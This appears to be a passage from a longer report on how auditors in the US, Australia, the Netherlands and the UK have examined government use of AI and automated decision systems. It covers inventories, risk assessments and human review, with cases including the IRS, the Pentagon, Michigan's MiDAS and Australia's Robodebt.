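Its follow-up report, dated 27 August 2026, found that the city had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations from 2023, which were to adopt a single AI framework, identify gaps in policy, and put policies in place for effective governance. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to develop a way of assessing risk.

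Most of the parts that would constrain an agency were still missing. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city's technology office had not yet set requirements for approving AI tools, defined acceptable use, or created procedures for checking data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias.

Agencies also took part in risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and decided for themselves which tools to report. Managers who expect a bad result have good reason not to volunteer, so voluntary assessments are least likely to cover the projects that most need them.

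The city said it was reviewing the recommendations and pointed to its annual report in March, which listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The number could have risen because agencies reported more fully or because they used more tools. It doesn't indicate how many tools agencies left out, but an auditor could look for those by comparing the list with agencies' software purchases.

City law also required the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess the risks of agencies' tools and handle complaints from the public. City Hall said in the summer that the budget included six posts for the office, but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

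### New York State: a review policy without a procedure

In April 2025, the comptroller published a similar audit of four state agencies, covering services for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. GovTech's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* quotes the audit's conclusion that central guidance and oversight were "inadequate". Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) mentions one of the sensitive uses, AI that monitors prisoners' phone calls, where a false alert could cast suspicion on an innocent person.

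An audit of four New York State agencies found that only the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had a policy requiring human review, and that it had no specific procedures to enforce the policy (*State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads*, 2025). The other three had no formal requirement for human oversight. The audit also found that agencies did not regularly audit their AI or train staff in its risks (Werner, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*, 2025).

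Officers at the other three agencies may well have checked the AI's output by listening to the calls it picked out. But a prisoner who challenged an alert would have had no written standard to cite.

The state's AI policy at the time already said that staff must make final decisions affecting the public, but the agencies had mostly not turned this rule into instructions for their own staff. An audit of the technology office's policy alone would have missed this.

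The DMV's policy also depended on what the department counted as AI. As Zou reported in 2026, the department left its face-matching system out of the state's first AI inventory. Auditors who select cases from an inventory will miss any system left out of it.

Comptroller DiNapoli made seven recommendations, including a stronger state policy, training, and regular audits by the agencies themselves. The technology office and several agencies said they would adopt or consider the recommendations. The DMV disputed some findings but agreed to make the proposed changes. DiNapoli also planned to propose a law requiring independent audits of AI systems.

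### Federal inventories: incomplete lists

Federal auditors also have to work with incomplete inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 uses in total, of which about 200 were in operation. Five of the 20 gave complete information about every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, and two had listed systems they later decided weren't AI.

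Some entries left out the system's stage, so a reader can't tell whether people should already be reviewing the system's output or whether the agency still has time to arrange that review.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 of them to correct their inventories. Ten of the 19 agreed with their recommendations, three partly agreed, four took no position and one disagreed. OMB agreed with one of its two recommendations and disagreed with the other.

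Agencies that agreed with GAO's recommendations did not always carry them out quickly. The Department of Homeland Security agreed and sent GAO its 2023 inventory as evidence, but GAO found that gaps remained. The Department of Veterans Affairs had still not carried out GAO's recommendation in September 2025, according to Harris, although the number of AI uses it reported had grown from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024. By spring 2026, the department had filled in every compliance field for its deployed high-impact uses. It may have done so because OMB's deadline came with a duty to switch off systems that failed to comply, while GAO can only make recommendations.

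Even an accurate public inventory may omit much of an agency's AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on the IRS, counted 126 active uses in the agency's internal inventory as of June 2025. The public list could leave out 65 of them because they were too sensitive to publish or were research and development projects exempt from public reporting.

PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* reports that the IRS had ten AI uses in August 2022 and later had 126, of which 61% were still in development. An auditor with access to the internal list could therefore check oversight while it could still change a system's design, but a journalist working from the public inventory would have trouble doing so.

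Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts* reports that GAO's eight recommendations included quality checks on inventory entries and clearer instructions to staff, so that the inventory covers every AI use. The IRS agreed to all eight. GAO lists those on coordination between business units and similar matters as open, and expected a progress report from the IRS in the fall of 2026.

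An inventory also records whether the agency considers a use high-impact, which determines whether OMB's human oversight practice applies. The Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded that the agency needed to classify such uses better and called for an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). A wrong classification can do more damage than a blank field, because it can make a system look compliant when staff have never applied the safeguards to it.

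### The IRS: checks that staff could not document

TIGTA, the inspector general that audited the IRS's chatbots, had already warned the agency about AI governance in *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (November 2024). The report recommended that the IRS set up its new governance structure faster and restrict staff access to outside generative AI sites. The IRS agreed to both recommendations. The federal inspectors general's shared website lists both as open, though such listings can lag behind the work done.

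TIGTA returned to the subject in September 2026 with an audit of how the IRS manages the risks of high-impact AI. In five cases, the auditors looked for documents showing how staff had tested the data. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that one case had documents describing numerous testing procedures and the other four had no testing documentation.

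In this case, the auditors also identified a cause, which was that managers in the research unit responsible for the AI inventory had not made it a priority to document the data checks or to set standard procedures for them. The managers said that staff had completed the checks and had considered whether the data suited each purpose, but they acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk.

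If the managers are right, the IRS did the work but had no common procedure and kept no proof. TIGTA warned that the lack of written procedures "may result in inaccurate, biased, or unreliable AI outputs", but it did not conclude that the data were bad. Five cases are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole agency, and the finding concerns data testing, not whether staff reviewed individual tax cases properly.

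The missing documents still matter for human review. For example, if a model learned from old tax returns in which one kind of small business was rare, an official checking its results for such a business should know to be careful. The official can't learn this from a data check that nobody wrote down.

The IRS agreed to adopt standard procedures for judging data and to document the results, and said it had already done so. TIGTA also found that the IRS needed to follow OMB's risk management rules more closely. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses "as of November 2026", about seven months after OMB's deadline.

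In a follow-up audit, auditors should therefore check whether each of those systems had a waiver to keep running after 3 April. Auditors can also test compliance with the IRS policy on AI governance, which calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses and waivers, and for the certification and oversight of high-impact pilots. The policy also lets a senior official override a decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact. Auditors could ask for each of these decisions and check whether the official has ever overridden one.

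Targeted News Service lists the original audit, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, as report 2026-208-059. This audit is separate from the chatbot audit.

Other inspectors general have described gaps less specifically. The Homeland Security inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups, but identified 20 areas of AI governance that needed improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). At the Department of Agriculture, auditors found that officials had put AI implementation ahead of security controls, MeriTalk reports. Security matters to oversight because reviewers can't rely on logs that an intruder could alter.

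### The Pentagon: ten uses and a shrinking oversight office

The Department of Defense has had principles for the responsible use of AI since 2020. In 2021 it added six tenets for putting them into practice, on matters such as governance, system requirements and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines whether these measures have affected particular projects.

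GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI use. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the answers included:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any requirements for this use match the responsible AI tenets? | Four respondents said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
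| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six said yes; four said no |

The first answer suggests that the department had tenets but no procedure for applying them. On four projects, respondents saw nothing in the system's requirements that reflected the tenets. Developers build and test a system to meet its requirements, so if those requirements don't include a way for an operator to check the system's output, the developers may not provide one.

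The three respondents who didn't know about monitoring may have worked on projects where a colleague had already arranged it. It is still a warning sign when the office responsible for a system can't say whether anyone will monitor it.

GAO cautions that ten selected uses can't show how common these problems are across the department. Officials had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. In an earlier audit, GAO found that the department's first AI inventory left out classified work. The survey shows that some projects have these gaps, but it doesn't establish that 40% of Pentagon AI has no matching requirements.

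Some results were better. All ten parts of the department had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to the selected use. Nine had established, or begun to establish, an oversight body in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

GAO also looked at the central offices that are supposed to help. A council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and had no charter that set out its duties or how often it should meet. GAO linked the gap in meetings to competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department said collaboration could have helped them with problems they ran into during those months.

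The division in charge of responsible AI was also understaffed, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In April, the department's records showed that 29 of the 64 tasks from 2022 were unfinished.

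The survey predates the department's January 2026 AI strategy. According to GAO, the strategy redefined responsible AI to include using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Auditors who repeat the survey will have to decide which definition of responsible AI to test against.

GAO recommended that the department define the council's role and meeting schedule and address the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations, and both remain open. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which is one of the stronger options an auditor has when an agency keeps agreeing to recommendations but doesn't act on them.

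### Michigan's MiDAS: harm outside the AI rules

The best-known American case of failed oversight of an automated system is the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's unemployment insurance agency began using in October 2013 to detect fraud. MiDAS followed rules that people had written, rather than learning from data. It compared claimants' records with information from employers and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two didn't match. If a claimant did not reply in time, or gave an answer that the rules treated as suspicious, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case.

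Many people never saw the questionnaire, because the agency had sent it to online accounts they no longer used. The agency demanded repayment with interest and penalties of up to four times the disputed amount, and took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped letting the computer decide alone in 2015 and later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency decided | Fraud findings | Share wrong |
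|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

The widely reported error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 fully automated cases. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

An auditor who asked only whether an official had taken part would have passed the 22,589 cases in the second row, though nearly 10,000 of them were wrong. The staff may have prevented some mistakes, since the error rate in these cases was about half that of the automated cases. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the figures can't show how much of the difference was due to staff.

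Many of today's AI audits would also miss MiDAS. OMB's memorandum excludes rule-based software, so a federal agency could leave a similar system out of its AI inventory. An auditor should ask for a list of every automated system that helps decide what happens to people, whether or not the agency calls it AI.

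## What audits and inquiries in other countries have found

Auditors in Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have found many of the same gaps as US auditors, including incomplete lists and missing risk assessments. The best-known failure in these countries, Australia's Robodebt scheme, used no machine learning. An audit of AI at Australia's tax office could also miss a rule-based system like Michigan's, because software that follows written rules isn't counted as AI there.

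### Australia's tax office: approval without a standard

In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office published its first audit of how an agency governs AI, which examined the tax office. In May 2024, the tax office had 43 of its own AI models in regular use. They mostly estimated the risk that a taxpayer's claim broke the rules. The auditors traced the 14 newest models from design to monitoring to compare how staff had built them with how they looked after them later.

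| Stage | What the tax office could show | What it couldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A clear business problem for 12 of the 14 models | Approval of 15 of the 33 documents setting out requirements |
| Development | Stored code for all 14 | That anyone had assessed bias in any of them |
| Deployment | Approval by the business area for all 14 | User acceptance tests or technical pass marks for any of them |
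| Production | Technical performance measures for one | That anyone monitored the effect of any of them on results, such as staff hours saved |

The business area approved every model, but without a pass mark it had no agreed basis for rejecting one. On checklists, staff marked all 33 requirements documents as "reviewed and accepted", although 15 had no evidence of approval. The tax office explained that staff finalise these documents when they deliver a model and may record updates elsewhere. In some cases, officers reviewed their own changes to a model's code.

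The audit found that 32 of the 43 models (74%) had no completed data ethics assessment. That figure overstates how often staff broke the rule, because since January 2022 the rule has applied only to new or significantly changed models. The tax office counted 24 models that needed an assessment, of which 14 (58%) lacked one, though the auditors thought the office read "significantly changed" too narrowly. Ten of the 14 newest models had an assessment, compared with one of the other 29. A rule that starts with new systems can leave older ones unexamined for years, and the EU's extra time for existing public systems may do the same.

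The tax office also had oversight bodies that did little. Its panel for difficult data ethics questions, set up in November 2021, had not met by April 2024. The data ethics team twice asked the data scientists for an update on an assessment of the models that check work-expense claims, but got no response. Staff completed a data ethics assessment of those models in December 2024, more than three years after the first of the newer models went live.

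Thirteen of the tax office's 43 models trigger automatic actions, and seven select cases for compliance action without anyone approving the choice, though an official may decide how those cases end. The office nevertheless says that none of the models makes a fully automated decision and that a human always makes the decisions that affect taxpayers.

The tax office reported that officers adjusted at least one claim in 97.86% of the closed cases that one work-expense model had selected, and in 99.60% for another. The models may be excellent at finding bad claims, officers may be reluctant to close a selected case without a change, or both. These rates can't be used to distinguish between the explanations because, as with the UK's model for benefit advances, they are based on the assumption that officials' decisions are correct.

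In 2021, the tax office began piloting a tool that reads the documents taxpayers send to support their work-expense claims. A draft evaluation of the 2022 tax season found no significant overall saving in processing time. The pilot was still running in July 2024, with no further evaluation of processing times completed.

The auditors also had trouble finding out what AI the tax office had. In September 2024, the office told them it had listed every use. A month later, it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, and in January 2025 it told the auditors about commercial software containing AI.

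The tax office agreed to all seven recommendations. It planned to finish a register of models by March 2025 and to have performance monitoring fully in place by December 2026. The Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, wrote that her office was still developing the ability to do more technical audits of AI. Like the US audits, this one therefore provides little evidence of whether the models or the officers were right.

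### Queensland's traffic cameras

Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) examined two systems at the Australian state's transport department. One uses cameras and image recognition to find drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. A supplier owns and runs the AI, and people check its output in two places before anyone receives a fine:

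| Step in 2024 | Number | Share passed on to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| The AI assesses images | 208.4 million assessments | 1.3% |
| The supplier's staff check those the AI flags | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Two officials at the state revenue office check each remaining case | 137,000 | 83% |
| The revenue office issues a fine | 114,000 | |

The supplier's staff rejected about 95% of what the AI flagged, and the revenue office dropped another 23,000 possible offences. These reviewers changed outcomes, unlike the Polish clerks, who altered fewer than 1% of profiles. Their job is also easier, because the photograph is the evidence and they can judge it without reading a file or phoning anyone. The AI seems to flag doubtful images freely, and the auditors say the supplier's many checks let people verify more of the AI's results while its accuracy improves.

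A high rejection rate doesn't show that the reviewers were right. The supplier's staff reject 19 of every 20 flags, so they mostly see innocent drivers and may let some offenders off by mistake. Officials at the revenue office are more likely to approve a wrongful fine, because five in six of their cases end in a fine and they have more reason to expect guilt.

According to the Queensland Audit Office, the department also audits the AI every week to check that its results agree with human assessments. This check would miss any error that the AI and the human reviewers share. The benefits office's planted cases would suit this work well, since staff could add photographs with known answers to the queue. Drivers can contest a fine in court, but many may prefer to pay.

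The auditors criticized the department's governance. It had set up a board, named risk owners and assessed the cameras' effect on privacy, but it had not done the full ethical risk assessment that state policy has required since September 2024. It also had no AI inventory and didn't know about all the systems its staff were using or developing.

Oversight was weaker for the second system, QChat, a chat assistant that the state government built for its employees. About 3,000 people in the department had used it. Managers didn't monitor the dashboard that showed how staff used it, and few staff had taken the training course. The difference makes some sense, because a camera can lead directly to a fine, but an official can also rely on a wrong answer from QChat when making a decision.

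The audit office recommended that all public bodies assess the ethical risks of AI "in use or under development". It also found that the government recommends starting the state's assessment tool as early as possible but doesn't say when or how often to repeat the assessment. The auditors pointed to a national framework that calls for reassessing the risks whenever a project moves between phases, similar to the stage checks in the benefits office.

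The departments agreed to the recommendations. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that the transport department planned to start using the state's assessment tool by the end of 2025 and to build a central view of its AI systems over the following 12 months.

### The Netherlands: nine algorithms examined closely

Dutch auditors examined individual systems in more depth. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) covers nine algorithms at nine organisations. The auditors favoured algorithms with a large effect on people or a high risk of misuse. They included simple rule-based software, so a Dutch system like MiDAS could have qualified. They assessed each algorithm against a framework covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics.

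Three of the nine met all the basic requirements, including one that partly automates decisions about whether people are medically fit to drive.

The other six failed for various reasons, which Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) sets out by agency:

- The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that judges the quality of passport photographs, and it couldn't independently verify that the judgements were correct. If the algorithm worked less well for some faces, the office might never know.
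- The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when crime is likely.
- The migration directorate had outsourced a system that searches for existing registrations of foreign nationals, without agreeing who was responsible for what.

Six of the nine organisations also didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so someone could have changed a threshold or a record without a reviewer knowing.

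Much like the invented benefits office, the housing benefit algorithm automatically pays applications that meet all the conditions and leaves the rest to an official. It failed the audit because of weak IT controls. According to answers given to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the system calculates benefits worth €15.8 billion a year for 5.7 million households, including those for childcare and health insurance.

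The auditors also warned that shutting down an algorithm can carry risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The State Secretary for Digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. But the court called the replies from the police and migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. Even when a government accepts an audit, the agency running the system may not.

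### The Netherlands: experiments without risk assessments

The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they used, had tried or had stopped using. Its report, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), counted 433 systems. Of these, 167 were experiments, 120 were in use, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status.

Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) examined whether the 287 systems that were live or experimental had risk assessments. The organisations reported an assessment for 132 systems and none for 81, and they didn't know whether the other 74 had one. More than half (155) therefore had no known assessment. Among the systems the organisations themselves considered high-risk under the EU's AI Act, a third had none.

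Several organisations said that they would assess the risks only when they took a system into use. One explained that its pilot was meant to find out how the AI would work and with what data, and that a risk analysis would follow. Others said that their systems used only public information or no personal data. That reason is sound for an offline experiment, but planning to assess the risks later is a weak reason if the pilot uses real people's files.

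Some organisations complained about paperwork. One said its developers spent so much time on accountability tasks, rather than building systems, that the effect could be paralysing. Many first used a short scan to decide whether a full assessment was necessary.

The organisations also had a reason to play down the risk, since a lower classification means fewer duties under the AI Act. Three of them used systems for comparing fingerprints, and one classed its system as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. The court noted that they might use the systems for different purposes, which could justify the different classes. An auditor would have to look at each use to check whether its class was justified.

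For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether the AI was meeting expectations. Only 22 of the 433 systems appeared in the public algorithm register, though not all of them had to be listed.

The organisations supplied all of these figures themselves, and the court did not check whether the lists were complete or the risk assessments sound. It makes no recommendations in this type of study. The true number of systems could well be higher, especially since one organisation worried that suppliers were adding AI to ordinary software without its knowledge.

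### The United Kingdom: many pilots, few public records

The UK's National Audit Office also relied on a survey for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of the 87 bodies that replied in autumn 2023, 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes, and 70% were piloting or planning it. As in the Netherlands, much of the activity was still at a stage when agencies could easily change a system.

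In March 2025, parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the government had no systematic way to bring together what departments learned from pilots. One department could therefore repeat a test that had already failed in another. The committee also found that departments had published only 33 records under the government's transparency standard for algorithms by January 2025. Neither inquiry tested how well officials checked an AI system's output.

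### Robodebt: the check that the government removed

Robodebt was simple automation that followed human-written rules. It shows what can happen when an agency removes the human work that made a crude data match usable.

Australia pays many welfare benefits according to what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office holds mainly annual figures. Before the scheme, a computer compared the two sets of records, and officials picked about 20,000 mismatches a year to investigate. They could ask the person for an explanation and obtain payslips from the employer, then work out what the person had earned in each fortnight. They sometimes averaged annual income instead, but did not routinely use averages to calculate debts on a large scale.

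The government began the new scheme in 2015 and automated most of it in 2016. The system sent people letters asking them to confirm or correct their income online. If they didn't respond, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, it spread their annual earnings evenly over the period and calculated a debt. At its height, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads their annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. A payslip or a call to the employer would have shown when they earned the money, but the new process left the accused person to get that evidence.

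The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid. In 2021, the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

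A Royal Commission, an inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Families told the commission that relatives had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

The commission also found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014, before the launch, that debts based on averaging might not comply with the law. Ministers and officials went ahead without changing the law. Later versions of the process gave people more help from staff but still used averaging, so the help couldn't fix the basic fault.

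Outside scrutiny also failed at first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the system's rules in 2017 and concluded that its debts were accurate given the information the department held. The arithmetic was correct, but the ombudsman did not address whether the department had enough information to claim a debt at all. The commission found that the departments had misled the ombudsman's office about the scheme.

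The commission recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. According to the Australian National Audit Office, the government responded in November 2023 by promising to ensure "appropriate oversight" of automation in service delivery, including AI.

### Which gaps recur, and which take closer inspection

| Examination | Main evidence | Systems before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Australian tax office, 2025 | Files on 14 models, with system walkthroughs | Traced live models back to their design; one tool still in pilot |
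| Queensland, 2025 | Policies, controls and case numbers for two systems | None examined |
| Netherlands, 2022 | Nine algorithms assessed against a detailed framework | None; the auditors chose only algorithms in use |
| Netherlands, 2024 | Questionnaires, and interviews at 11 organisations | 167 experiments, as described by the organisations |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | Survey of 87 bodies | Pilots and plans, as described by the bodies |

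Audits and inquiries in all three countries found incomplete records of where agencies use AI, as they did in the United States. Both Australian audits and the Dutch survey also found that risk assessments were missing, and raised doubts about whether anyone knew how well the systems were working, although Queensland did monitor its cameras.

Auditors found other faults only by examining a particular system or project. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed that Australian officers were reviewing their own code, or that a Dutch agency couldn't verify its own passport-photo checks. An agency that believed its access controls were sound would also have said so in a survey, but auditors found that six of the nine Dutch organisations did not know who had access.

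None of these audits measured how many wrong outputs reviewers catch. The Queensland figures come closest because they show how many cases people rejected at each step, but nobody reported deciding a sample of cases a second time to check the results.

Auditors rarely examined a system before launch. Two of the five examinations counted experiments or pilots, but relied on what agencies said about them. The Australian tax audit looked closely at development, but almost entirely after the models were already affecting taxpayers. Auditors have a reason to start with live systems, since that is where people are being harmed now. Robodebt is the clearest example of the harm in waiting. An auditor who had asked for the legal advice in early 2015 could have found the central fault before the scheme sent its first letter.
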